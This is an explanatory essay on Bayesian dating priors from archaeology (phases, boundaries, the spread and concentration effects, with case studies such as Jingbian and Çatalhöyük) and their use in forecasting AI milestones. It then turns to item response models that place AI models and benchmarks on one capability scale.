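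Over ten years, two events span 3.3 years on average, and ten events span 8.2 years. The chance that all ten fall within some three-year stretch is about 1 in 7,000. A forecaster who uses this prior for ten milestones has practically ruled out a short burst of progress before looking at any evidence, probably without meaning to.

Archaeologists usually avoid the problem by grouping events that belong together, such as the burials in one cemetery, into phases. Each phase starts and ends with an undated event called a boundary. In the model that Bronk Ramsey describes, the boundaries can fall anywhere as long as they are in order, and each event in the phase is equally likely to fall anywhere between them. If the phase lasts s years, each of its n events has density 1/s, so together they contribute a factor of 1/sⁿ. This exactly cancels the sⁿ growth in the number of ways to place them, so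 long phases no longer have an advantage.

Historic England's *Bayesian Chronological Modelling* shows how much the grouping matters, using simulated measurements from two imaginary sites. People used Site A for 200 years and Site B for 40. Most archaeologists looking at the separate radiocarbon dates would conclude that both sites lasted several hundred years, because measurement error scatters the dates well beyond the true limits. A model that assumed only that each site's samples came from one continuous period of use showed that Site B was much shorter-lived, and gave estimated start and end dates compatible with the true ones.

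Bronk Ramsey's dating program, OxCal, builds larger models from a few commands, explained in its *Analysis Operations and Models*. *Sequence* puts its contents in order, *Phase* groups events without ordering them, and *Boundary* marks a start or an end. To state a partial order in which A came before B and C, and both came before D, the user writes a sequence of A, then a phase containing B and C, then D, with a boundary at each end. Phases that follow one another share a boundary if they meet and have separate boundaries if there is a gap between them.

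Treating a milestone as an ordinary date rather than a boundary can change its estimated date considerably. In a reply to a user, *Re: "date" or "boundary"?* (2021), Bronk Ramsey explained that phases separated by boundaries have similar lengths in the prior, however many samples each contains. If ordinary dates separate them, phases with more events are generally longer. For example, a fixed period of 14 years might contain ten coding milestones, then Automated Coder, then two later milestones. Automated Coder's expected date is 11 years into the period if it is the eleventh of thirteen ordinary dates, but 7 years in if it is a boundary between two phases. The four-year difference arises only because the forecaster thought of more milestones before Automated Coder than after it.

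Boundaries don't remove the bias completely, because a site with many layers has many boundaries. Nicholls and Jones showed that if every ordered set of boundary dates is equally likely, the prior has the same bias toward long spans between the first and last boundaries. With six layers, it makes a span of 200 years about thirty times as likely as a span of 100 years, provided both are short compared with the whole period.

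Their alternative makes every span equally likely. To draw a set of dates from it:

1. Pick a span at random between 0 and R.
2. Pick a starting date at random from those that leave room for the span.
3. Scatter the remaining boundaries at random between the start and the end, and sort them.

For M layers, the new prior is the old one multiplied by s¹⁻ᴹ/(R − s), which cancels the old prior's bias toward long spans. OxCal applies this correction by default.

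Nicholls and Jones compared the two priors on seven charcoal samples from six layers at the mouth of the Shag River in southern New Zealand, where archaeologists disagreed about how long people had lived there. The uniform order prior gave longer occupations, with earlier starts and later ends. The measurements were 26 times as probable under the uniform-span prior, which strongly supports it over this one alternative. However, the seven samples were a small part of a larger collection, and Nicholls and Jones believed that changing the prior would make no significant difference for the data sets in earlier Bayesian studies. The choice of prior matters when the measurement errors are nearly as large as the span, since precise measurements largely determine the dates under either prior. Future milestones have no measurements, so the prior has its full effect on their dates.

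For ten milestones over ten years, the uniform-span prior lowers the expected span from 8.2 years to 5 and raises the chance of a span under three years from 1 in 7,000 to 3 in 10. It doesn't solve the horizon problem, because the expected wait for the next milestone is a quarter of the horizon, regardless of the number of milestones. That wait is 2.5 years with a ten-year horizon and 10 years with a forty-year one.

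Both approaches also have side effects when the gaps between events are small compared with the measurement errors. The uniform order prior can push the events' dates apart (the spread effect), and phases can squeeze them together (the concentration effect).

### What a rate adds

Nicholls and Jones showed that the uniform order prior is equivalent to assuming that events occur at a constant rate over the whole period. For four milestones in ten years, that rate is 0.4 a year, and a forecaster who extends the horizon to forty years cuts it to 0.1. It makes more sense to estimate the rate from milestones that AI has already reached.

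The standard model for this is the Poisson process. Joyce (2014), in *A short introduction to Bayesian statistics, part III*, defines it as a process in which events occur independently and at the same rate in every time interval. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, work out what to expect when the rate is constant but unknown.

Suppose AI reached six milestones in the past three years, and call the unknown yearly rate λ. The calculation goes as follows:

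1. Start with a prior density proportional to 1/λ. This gives a rate between 1 and 2 a year the same weight as a rate between 10 and 20, so it makes no difference whether the forecaster counts in months or years.
2. Multiply by the likelihood of six arrivals in three years, which is proportional to λ⁶e^(−3λ). The posterior for the rate is then proportional to λ⁵e^(−3λ), with a mean of two a year.
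3. For any given rate, the chance of no arrival in the next t years is e^(−λt). Averaged over the posterior, it is (1 + t/3)⁻⁶.

This probability falls to one half at t = 3(2^(1/6) − 1) = 0.37 years, so the median wait for the next milestone is about 4.4 months. It falls to one tenth at about 1.4 years, which is the 90% upper bound. If the forecaster knew the rate was two a year, the median would be nearly the same, at 4.2 months, but the upper bound would be 1.15 years. Not knowing the rate therefore mainly adds to the chance of a long wait.

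The forecast no longer needs a horizon. If a fourth year passes without a new milestone, the median wait rises to 5.9 months, which is more sensible than the result under the uniform order prior, where a delay shortens the predicted wait.

The estimate also depends on how the milestones are counted. If the forecaster started the three-year period at the first of the six milestones, that milestone was certain to be in the count and carries no information about the rate. With the other five, the median is 5.4 months and the upper bound is 1.8 years. For a period fixed in advance, Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one imaginary arrival, mainly so that the formula also works when nothing has happened yet. The median is then 3.7 months and the upper bound 1.2 years. They also advise against using the rule to forecast much further ahead than the record goes back, and prefer a prior based on background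 knowledge where there is any.

However, the model treats milestones as interchangeable, so it cannot account for the seventh being far harder than the first six. For the four milestones in the earlier example, it would put the last an average of 2.4 years away, even if that milestone were an AI that outdoes every human expert.

### When the rate changes or the list is biased

The formula uses only the number of arrivals and the length of the record. It gives the same forecast whether the six milestones arrived evenly, mostly at the start or mostly at the end. The table shows what happens to the forecast when the story behind the six is different:

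| What happened | Arrivals counted | Years counted | Median wait | 90% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six independent arrivals at a steady rate | 6 | 3 | 4.4 months | 1.4 years |
| Five of the six came in the last year, and only that year counts | 5 | 1 | 1.8 months | 7 months |
| Only one came in the last two years, and only those count | 1 | 2 | 2 years | 18 years |
| The six came in two model releases, three in each | 2 | 3 | 1.2 years | 6.5 years |
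| The forecaster listed three of the six only after AI had reached them | 3 | 3 | 9.4 months | 3.5 years |

When the pace changes, using only recent data is reasonable, but it leaves fewer arrivals to learn from. A forecaster who looks at the data before choosing the period can also pick one that gives the answer they prefer.

Mathematics provides a recent example of a rate that changed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In the 20 months to August 2025, 111 of them went from "open" to "solved", or about 5.6 a month. With that many solutions, the constant-rate model would put the true rate within about 15% of that figure with 90% confidence. But this assumes the rate stays the same, and a longer record of the old rate would not make the forecast more accurate if the rate changed. A year later, AI systems were solving open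 problems across mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI, or people relying heavily on AI, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026.

Results also arrive in batches. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems on October 6, 2026. A model that counted these as 372 independent arrivals would infer an enormous daily rate and predict the following day badly. For timing, they are closer to one arrival, whose date depended on when the company chose to publish. Recorded dates can also be too late. Quanta Magazine notes that some of the 111 Erdős problems had been solved years before, and that their status changed only when somebody rediscovered or checked the solution.

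The last row of the table concerns milestones chosen after the fact. People listing past achievements tend to remember what succeeded. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used remembered conjectures to estimate how long mathematical problems stay open. It says that an old conjecture is probably more likely to be remembered if someone solved it, which makes problems look quicker to solve than they are. It also notes that especially hard conjectures may be more famous, which would bias the estimate the other way because they take longer to solve.

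A list of AI milestones can have both biases. Forecasters may add an achievement because a new model has just managed it, which inflates the rate, or may keep only the famous hard problems, which lowers it. To correct for this, they should write down the list and the starting date in advance and count the failures. OpenAI's mathematics results at least come with such a count. According to Leech and colleagues, the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to roughly 9% of the attempts.

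## Errors found in archaeological dating models

Researchers have measured the spread effect in simulations and found signs of both the spread and concentration effects at real sites.

### Two events with the same measured date

Suppose a laboratory gives two events the same measured date, each with a standard error of σ, so that about two-thirds of such measurements fall within σ of the truth. If the order of the events is unknown, the best estimate for both is the measured date. If one event is known to have come first, applying the uniform order prior is equivalent to drawing two dates from a bell curve around the measured date and giving the earlier one to the first event. The difference between two such draws has a standard deviation of √2σ, and its average size is 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ. With a standard error of 100 years, the model therefore puts the events 113 years apart on average, even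 though their measured dates are identical.

The distance grows with the number of events. In this table, all the events have the same measured date, and the dates of the last event count from there:

| Events | Average time from first to last | Average date of the last event | 95% interval for the last event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 | −1.96σ to 1.96σ |
| 2 | 1.13σ | 0.56σ | −1.00σ to 2.24σ |
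| 6 | 2.53σ | 1.27σ | 0.10σ to 2.64σ |
| 10 | 3.08σ | 1.54σ | 0.50σ to 2.80σ |

If all ten events really happened on the measured date, the spread effect would make the interval for the last one exclude that date. The interval would also be about 40% narrower than the interval for a single event, so the estimate would look more precise despite being wrong.

### Steier and Rom's simulations

In *The Use of Bayesian Statistics for 14C Dates of Chronologically Ordered Samples*, Steier and Rom (2000) tested dating models that use the known order of samples. They simulated the measurements because they knew of no suitable set of real samples with known ages. Their first experiment used six samples in a known order, with a measurement error of 100 years and equal gaps of 0 to 1,000 years between samples. When the gaps were well above 100 years, including the order hardly changed the dates. When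 the gaps were short, the model spread the samples over the whole range that the errors allowed, and the result depended on the size of the error rather than on the true ages.

They then gave all six samples a true date of 1000 BC and added random measurement error. The 95% interval for the last sample missed 1000 BC in 14 of 20 runs, whereas a calibrated interval would miss in about one.

Pairs of samples gave better results, but still too many errors. Steier and Rom simulated 1,000 ordered pairs for each of a range of gaps. Before they imposed the order, about 5% of the intervals missed the true date, which is the expected rate. Afterwards, up to 12% did. The rate returned to 5% only when the true gap exceeded the measurement error, and at gaps that large the order had almost no influence on the dates. The order therefore made the dates more precise mainly in the cases where it also made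 the intervals miss too often.

The problem is worse where the calibration curve, which converts radiocarbon measurements into calendar years, is flat. Samples from anywhere between 750 and 400 BC, the Hallstatt period of the European Iron Age, give nearly the same radiocarbon measurement. Steier and Rom simulated six samples dating from 750 to 725 BC, five years apart. When dated separately, each sample could have come from almost any part of the period. When the model also used their order, it divided the 350 years into six roughly equal parts, and its intervals for the three latest samples excluded their true dates. With enough samples, the model always dates the last one to around 420 BC with a small stated error, whatever its real age.

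Steier and Rom doubted that a better all-purpose prior would solve this. They considered one that makes the probability of a gap inversely proportional to its length, but it pulled the samples together instead of pushing them apart. They exempted cases where the gaps are known. The standard example is rings from a single log, because counting them gives the exact number of years between any two samples.

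### Bronk Ramsey's reply and the concentration effect

Bronk Ramsey (2000) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Comment on ‘The Use of Bayesian Statistics for 14C Dates’*. He accepted that the prior was unsuitable for the six-sample experiments but pointed out that the order was not the cause. The cause is the prior's bias toward long spans. Ten events with identical measured dates and no known order also span 3.08σ on average, since sorting ten draws doesn't change the distance between the earliest and the latest. The order only determines which event gets which date.

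To correct the bias, he put a boundary before the first event and another after the last, and he reported that the six-sample experiments then gave the expected results. Boundaries don't help with pairs, because the bias appears only with three or more events.

For pairs of events, Bronk Ramsey relied on the meaning of a 95% interval. It should contain the truth in 95% of the situations the prior describes, but not necessarily in 95% of a particular kind that a critic picks out, such as pairs of the same age. This is correct, but it means the interval is trustworthy only if near-simultaneous events are as rare in reality as in the prior. Near-simultaneous events are normal if a family dug all its storage pits in one summer, or if one AI model passed ten benchmarks on its release.

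He also argued that the choice of prior often matters less than people expect, because many sites have only a few dates, and those are reasonably far apart. He advised trying several priors to see whether the conclusions change.

Boundaries can produce the opposite error, which Guérin and colleagues describe as the concentration effect. The more dates a phase contains, the more strongly the model favors a short phase, which pulls the dates closer together. For ten events with identical measured dates, boundaries cut the average span from 3.08σ to about 0.8σ, which is an improvement if the events really were close together.

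Adding boundaries may not improve on the uniform order prior where the measurements fit every year equally well. Suppose ten events fall in a flat stretch of 350 years like this. With the uniform order prior, their average span is 9/11 of the stretch, or 286 years. With boundaries that can lie anywhere, it is one third of the stretch, or 117 years, whether there are five events or fifty. The measurements contain no information about the span, so the difference of about 170 years comes entirely from the prior.

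### Jingbian: more samples, a less certain duration

Guérin and colleagues looked for both effects in real data, starting with a deposit of loess, or windblown dust, at Jingbian in China. They chose ten samples from 90 cm of loess, all about 15,000 years old by luminescence dating, which estimates when sunlight last reached the grains. Seven of the dates agreed with the average, 14,600 years, within one standard error, and the other three agreed within two. The dust could therefore have built up quickly, even though each sample must be older than the one above it.

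The team dated the samples in BayLum with and without the order. The program converged in about 5,000 steps without the order, but the team ran it for 10 million steps when the order was included. The ordered dates formed a smooth sequence, as if dust had accumulated steadily, but only half of them still agreed with the average at the 68% level.

The next test varied the number of samples. The team always kept the top and bottom samples and included none, two, five or all eight of those in between. Including more samples lengthened the estimated time between top and bottom and widened its 95% interval. Only the run with two samples allowed a duration of zero.

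The estimate's dependence on the number of samples is stronger evidence of a fault than its exclusion of zero. Nobody knows how long the dust took to accumulate, but 90 cm of it can't have settled in an instant, so excluding zero is not an error in itself. But the top and bottom samples were the same in every run, so the true time between them was the same too. Extra dates from the middle should have made the estimate more certain, or at least no less certain.

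### Çatalhöyük: three programs, three answers

The second case was the east mound at Çatalhöyük, a large Neolithic settlement in Turkey. An earlier project led by Alex Bayliss had obtained 49 radiocarbon dates from 46 samples there to find out when people first settled the site. If the samples were evenly spaced, they would be about 20 years apart, but the laboratory errors alone were 40 to 50 years. Flat stretches of the calibration curve made the calendar dates much less certain than that.

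Guérin and colleagues ran these data through OxCal, BayLum and a third program, Chronomodel, which allows each date an extra error of unknown size. This makes Chronomodel tolerant of bad measurements but also enlarges the spread effect. The programs gave these 95% intervals for the start of the mound:

| Program | Start of the mound | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| OxCal | 7144–7079 BC | 65 years |
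| Chronomodel | 7487–7221 BC | 266 years |
| BayLum | 7373–7217 BC | 156 years |

The OxCal interval doesn't overlap the Chronomodel or BayLum intervals. It is for the boundary at the start of the mound, while the other two are for the lowest sample in it. The boundary comes before every sample in the mound, so OxCal's date should be the earliest of the three, but it is the latest. Chronomodel also used an older calibration curve than the other two. OxCal and BayLum used the same curve as each other, so the choice of curve can't explain why those two disagree.

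No written records survive from the period, so the true date is unknown. Comparing the intervals shows that at least one is probably wrong, but not which one. Guérin and colleagues therefore compared each result with the separate radiocarbon dates. The lowest sample in the mound, taken alone, dates to 7326–7049 BC. All the samples from the first layer fit a date of about 7314 BC, but OxCal's interval for the start of the mound excludes that date. About half of Chronomodel's interval is earlier than 7326 BC. BayLum's interval was closest to the measurements, although it also excludes dates they allow, those after about 7220 BC.

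OxCal also dated two of the samples to within 23 and 24 years, in a period where the calibration curve is flat. An interval much narrower than the measurements could support is a warning sign, even when the true date is unknown.

The team's own estimate, 7326–7077 BC, comes from the separate radiocarbon dates, without using the models. The OxCal date leaves a gap of about 400 years between the end of the neighboring settlement of Boncuklu and the start of Çatalhöyük, and an earlier start would shorten it. In a report on the first draft, *Review of The conflict between sampling resolution and stratigraphic constraints* (2025), a referee called the disagreement between the programs interesting and important for their users, but found the explanation of its causes unclear. The team revised the paper before publication.

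### Bad dates and wrong orders

Seven of the 46 samples at Çatalhöyük didn't fit the sequence at all. Six were hackberry seeds and one was a bone from a stillborn sheep, and nobody knows why their dates were wrong. When a model puts events in order, a bad date can shift the whole sequence rather than just its own sample, because every later event must come after it and every earlier event before it.

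Some misfits are unavoidable, because about one radiocarbon measurement in 20 should fall outside its 95% range even if the laboratory does everything right (Hamilton and Krus, *The Myths and Realities of Bayesian Chronological Modeling Revealed*). Others have physical causes. For example, charcoal from the middle of an old tree can be much older than the fire that burned it.

Assuming the wrong order does as much damage as using a bad date. Suppose a forecaster estimates that AI reached milestone B on January 1 and milestone A on September 15, each with a standard error of three months, but assumes that A came first. The uniform order prior then puts A in mid-April and B in early June. Each date moves by five months while its standard error falls from 3 months to 2.2, so two fair estimates become worse but look more precise.

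The order must also come from evidence other than the dates. Hamilton and Krus criticize recent American studies that sorted radiocarbon dates from oldest to youngest and then gave the model that order as prior knowledge. This counts the same evidence twice. If two events were simultaneous, measurement error alone would put their measured dates 1.13σ apart on average. Sorting them by those dates and then imposing the order increases the average gap to about 1.7σ. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake by taking the order of milestones from their estimated dates and then using it to refine those dates.

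### A "Bayesian illusion"?

Hans-Christoph Strien, a specialist in the pottery of central Europe's first farmers, objected to Bayesian models that put the spread of these farmers later than he thought possible and left a gap of up to two centuries between their culture and the next in the Rhine valley. The modelers defended their results in *Seeking the Holy Grail* (Banffy, Bayliss and colleagues, 2018). Strien replied in *‘Robust chronologies’ or ‘Bayesian illusion’* (2019) that the method, as currently used, produces only "an illusion of robustness".

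Strien's best-known type of evidence is a correlation between the number of radiocarbon dates in a phase and the phase's estimated length. In a model of six pottery phases in Alsace, the rank correlation was 0.89. The shortest phase, with two dates, was estimated at about 12 years, and the longest, with 15 dates, at about 67. Strien concludes that OxCal had simply spread the dates evenly along a flat part of the calibration curve.

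The correlation between sample count and phase length could also arise because a longer phase leaves more pits and graves to date. Boundaries should also prevent the number of samples from determining a phase's length, at least in the prior. Rerunning the model with the same number of dates in every phase would be a better test. Strien predicts that the phases would then all come out equally long, so different lengths would count against his argument.

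Another of his experiments is more convincing because it changes the model but keeps the same measurements for the phases in question. He treated one stage of the later Alsatian sequence either as a single phase or as several, and either included or left out a further phase at the end. The boundary dates moved by up to 38 years, although how finely an archaeologist divides pottery styles should not affect when the styles changed.

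Strien also rebuilt a model of the farmers' expansion using dates from different materials. The estimated start was around 5290 BC using only dates from bone, and around 5395 BC using only dates from charcoal and cereals. If one material gives biased dates, changing the prior will not correct them.

Hamilton and Krus defend the method against skeptics who consider it unscientific. They agree that the prior is subjective, but argue that a published model shows every assumption, so other people can dispute them. When an archaeologist judges dates by eye, nobody else can inspect the assumptions. They recommend sensitivity analysis, changing one part of the prior and rerunning the model to see how much the answer depends on it. They also recommend simulating a site before paying for measurements, to find out how many dates are needed to answer the question.

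They also warn archaeologists against forcing a model's dates into the period they already expect, because doing so would prevent them from learning anything new. They advise against choosing between models by OxCal's agreement index, a score for how well a model fits the measurements. A score below 60 indicates a conflict, but if two models both pass, the one with the higher score is not necessarily more probable.

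This is a good answer to careless use, and Strien's experiment with the phases is the kind of sensitivity analysis they recommend. It is a weaker answer to the spread effect, which appeared at Jingbian even though the order was right and the assumptions were public. Dating without a model is not safe either, as the separate radiocarbon dates in Historic England's simulation showed.

### Reporting a range of priors

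If no single prior is neutral, a modeler can run the model with many priors and report every date that any of them allows. This is called robust Bayesian analysis. Steier, Rom and Puchegger, in *New Methods and Critical Aspects in Bayesian Mathematics for 14C Calibration*, tried it on two samples measured at AD 1000 and AD 1030, each with an error of 100 years, where the first was known to be older. They used a family of priors in which the probability of a gap between the samples falls exponentially with its length. Each prior has a different average gap, which the modeler chooses.

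The uniform order prior is the extreme member, with an infinite average gap. It makes a gap of between 10,000 and 20,000 years a hundred times as likely as a gap of under 100 years, which is absurd for two layers of the same site. At the other extreme, an average gap of zero gives both samples the same date. The results for the older sample were:

| Prior | 95% interval for the older sample | Width |
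|---|---|---|
| No order | AD 804–1196 | 392 years |
| Uniform order prior | AD 786–1116 | 330 years |
| Average gap close to zero | AD 876–1154 | 278 years |
| All average gaps from 30 to 1,000 years, joined | AD 788–1144 | 356 years |

Knowing the order therefore narrows the interval by about 9%, not the 16% obtained with the uniform order prior. This small gain is real because it no longer depends on one arbitrary choice of gap. For the six Hallstatt samples, the joined intervals were almost as wide as those calculated without the order. Steier and colleagues found this plausible, since knowing the order doesn't determine which part of a flat stretch the samples come from.

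Weninger, Steier and colleagues developed the method further in *Robust Bayesian Analysis, an Attempt to Improve Bayesian Sequencing*. Their simplest example is the Iceman, the prehistoric man whose body emerged from melting ice in the Alps in 1991, and the wooden shaft of his axe. If the axe was his, its wood can't be younger than he is. With the uniform order prior, this constraint wrongly ruled out the earliest of the man's possible dates, since he may have made the shaft from fresh wood shortly before he died. The joined intervals kept those dates. The conclusion that the shaft is no younger than about 3100 BC is safe, because it held under every prior.

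A joined 95% interval has at least a 95% probability of containing the true date if the set includes the right prior and the measurements and the order are sound. Choosing the set takes judgment. An extreme prior, such as one that requires a gap of a thousand years, would make the joined interval too wide to be useful, so the modeler has to remove priors that conflict with the measurements. In a model of the Bronze Age Aegean with about 100 radiocarbon dates, Weninger and colleagues removed 26 of 46 priors for this reason. They concede that this uses the measurements twice and that the cutoff is partly arbitrary. The remaining priors gave wider intervals for most events than OxCal's usual prior did, but they did not consistently shift the dates earlier or later.

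### Clusters of AI milestones

Steier and Rom's results for bell-shaped errors depend only on the ratio between the true gap and the measurement error, so they apply to months as well as centuries. The relevant date for an AI milestone is its crossing date, when the best available AI system first reached it. AI milestones meet the conditions for the spread effect. Their crossing dates are often uncertain by months, because testers skip some models and benchmarks saturate, and the milestones arrive in clusters, since one new model can pass several at once.

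Suppose that on May 1 no model can pass any of five milestones, and that on November 1 testers find a model that passes all five. With no other evidence, each crossing date could be any day in those six months, much as the Hallstatt samples could come from any part of their period. A single release in September may have passed all five, but the uniform order prior spaces the milestones a month apart, on about the first of June, July, August, September and October. A forecaster who extrapolates that spacing will expect a sixth in November, though it may not be passed until the next major release.

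The uniform order prior suits AI even less than it suits archaeology. Each layer of dust at Jingbian settled after the one below, so the true gaps between layers were small but not zero. AI milestones can have exactly the same crossing date, but the prior assigns this a probability of zero. When one model reaches several milestones, it is better to date the release and treat them as a single event, as with the hundreds of mathematics results that OpenAI published in one day.

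Errors that affect the whole cluster need to be treated separately. If testers always publish a few weeks after a release, all the recorded dates are late by a similar amount, which moves the cluster but doesn't stretch it. A model that treats these errors as independent will stretch it anyway. Guérin and colleagues allowed for shared errors from the laboratory's equipment when they modeled Jingbian.

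A forecaster can check for the spread effect without knowing the true dates:

1. Estimate each crossing date from its own evidence, without the order.
2. Add the order, change nothing else, and run the model again.
3. Compare the two intervals for each milestone.

If the intervals barely move, the order does no harm but adds little. If they move a lot, the forecaster should look at the estimates from the first run. Estimates that clearly contradict the order suggest a bad date or a wrong order. If the estimates overlap so much that no order is visible, the new gaps come mostly from the prior.

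The comparison has to be made milestone by milestone, because summary figures can hide the problem. Guérin and colleagues scored how often all the dates stayed within their original 95% intervals when the order was imposed, relative to how often they would without it. At Jingbian this score fell as the number of samples rose. But for ten events with identical measured dates, the score is a perfect 1, even though the order moves the first and last events 3.08σ apart. The total span doesn't reveal this shift either, since it averages 3.08σ with or without the order.

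Two further runs can test the span from the first milestone to the last. One leaves out the middle milestones, as at Jingbian, to see whether the span depends on how many the forecaster listed. The other adds boundaries. For the five milestones between May and November, the average span is four months with the uniform order prior and two months with boundaries, and it would be zero if a single release passed all five. A forecaster who can't find out which models passed which milestones should report the whole range, from zero to four months.

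## Putting AI models and benchmarks on one difficulty scale

Item response models use test scores to estimate the distances between milestones, instead of filling them in with assumptions as archaeologists' priors do. Psychologists developed these models for education, where students often sit different exams. The models estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, much as a chess website rates both players and puzzles.

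*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treats AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers work, uses the same equation for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new scores come in.

### From capability to score

The equation is:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

- **C** is the capability of the AI model.
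- **D** is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as C.
- **α** is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability.
- **σ** is the link function, the curve that converts the difference between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Here it is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

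An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of σ(0), or 50%.

For example, GPT-5 has a capability of 150 on the index. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 is therefore 4.6 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and multiplying this gap by the slope gives 0.97. Since e^(−0.97) is about 0.38, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.38), or 72%.

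Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A shallow slope usually means the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. WeirdML can compare AI models over a wide range of capability, while ARC-AGI distinguishes more sharply between models near its difficulty and saturates sooner. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the best AI models would take about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and two and a half years to do so on WeirdML.

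### Comparing AI models that never took the same test

Suppose that three AI models, K, L and M, have taken two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| AI model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | – |
| L | 88% | 27% |
| M | – | 73% |

K and M have no test in common, but L took both. With a slope of 1, the equation can be turned around to give C − D = ln(score/(1 − score)). The calculation then goes as follows:

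1. K's score of 50% makes its capability equal to the difficulty of X.
2. L's score of 88% puts it 2 units above X.
3. L's score of 27% puts it 1 unit below Y, so Y is 3 units harder than X.
4. M's score of 73% puts it 1 unit above Y, and therefore 4 units above K.

The comparison depends entirely on L. If a badly worded prompt had cut L's score on Y to 12%, Y would seem 4 units harder than X and M would seem 5 units above K, even though K's and M's scores had not changed.

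In practice the slopes are also unknown, so each benchmark adds two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope. Placing a new benchmark on the scale requires scores from at least two AI models of different capability.

In real data, the link between two benchmarks can be weak even when several AI models have scores on both. Epoch AI published scores on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (problems up to research level). Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, has a score only on GSM8K, and GPT-5 has scores only on the other two. Five AI models have scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME, ranging from 82% to 92% on GSM8K and from 1% to 7% on the mock AIME. GSM8K was nearly too easy for these models and the mock AIME nearly too hard, so their scores give only a rough estimate of the difference in difficulty. The full index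 relies on many other benchmarks to strengthen such links.

### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They left out AI models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself in a consistent way. The other scores came from outside sources, which often used different prompts or software.

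The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The program doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in capability over time is a result of the fit rather than an assumption.

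The scores can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving every slope, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an easy benchmark of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Their ratio is meaningless, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. The estimates changed little when the researchers used other benchmarks as the reference.

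The equation explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. A cruder link function, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, predicted held-out scores about equally well. We therefore can't tell from the data which curve is right, although the choice affects distances on the difficulty scale.

Some of the errors reflect specialization, which a single number for capability can't represent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether AI can tell where a photo was taken.

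Developers may also train for the benchmarks they advertise. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading companies had reported in their own announcements with benchmarks they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, but random splits often produced similar differences. Because the comparison used only 19 benchmarks, it is weak evidence that such training has little effect.

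Using average scores instead of answers to individual questions causes another problem. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, each half would count as much as the original, so the benchmark would have twice the influence on the scale. Extra undated layers influenced the archaeological dates in a similar way.

### How fast the frontier has moved

Using data from 2023 onward on AI models that were the best available when they came out, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's rise is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or roughly 13 points on the current index.

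To make the units easier to interpret, they compared capability with METR's time horizon. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit). In their conversion, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

The trend doesn't depend much on which benchmarks are included. Repeating the fit 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, gave a median of 0.54 units a year. The trend depends more on the period covered. Adding the sparse scores from 2019 to 2022 lowered the estimate to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46, almost entirely below the original interval.

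The team also estimated how much of the trend comes from better algorithms. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by the same recipe at several sizes. Within these families, ten times as much training compute added about 0.39 units. With compute held fixed, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year, though anything from 0.1 to 0.5 is plausible. If AI companies stopped increasing their training compute, progress could therefore continue at between a fifth and nine-tenths of its current rate.

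### The current index

The equation in the current index is the same, but Epoch AI has changed much of the rest:

| | Ho and colleagues | Current index |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 38 | 41 |
| Method of fitting | Least squares | Bayesian |
| Which AI models qualify | Those with scores on at least four benchmarks | Those with at least four scores between 10% and 90% |
| Zero and unit | WinoGrande has difficulty 0 and slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 |

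The figure of 41 benchmarks comes from Epoch AI's *Overview*. The Bayesian method lets Epoch AI publish a 90% credible interval for each capability. The method allows more random variation on some benchmarks than on others, and less for scores near 0% or 100% than for scores near 50%. For example, a benchmark with a typical error of 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% would have a typical error of about 4 points at an expected score of 5%.

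The intervals vary greatly in width. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.1 has an interval of 148.6 to 150.8, while StableLM 7B, a small model from April 2023, has one of about 33 to 72. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no interval only because Epoch AI fixed their values by definition, so every other interval describes a position relative to those two.

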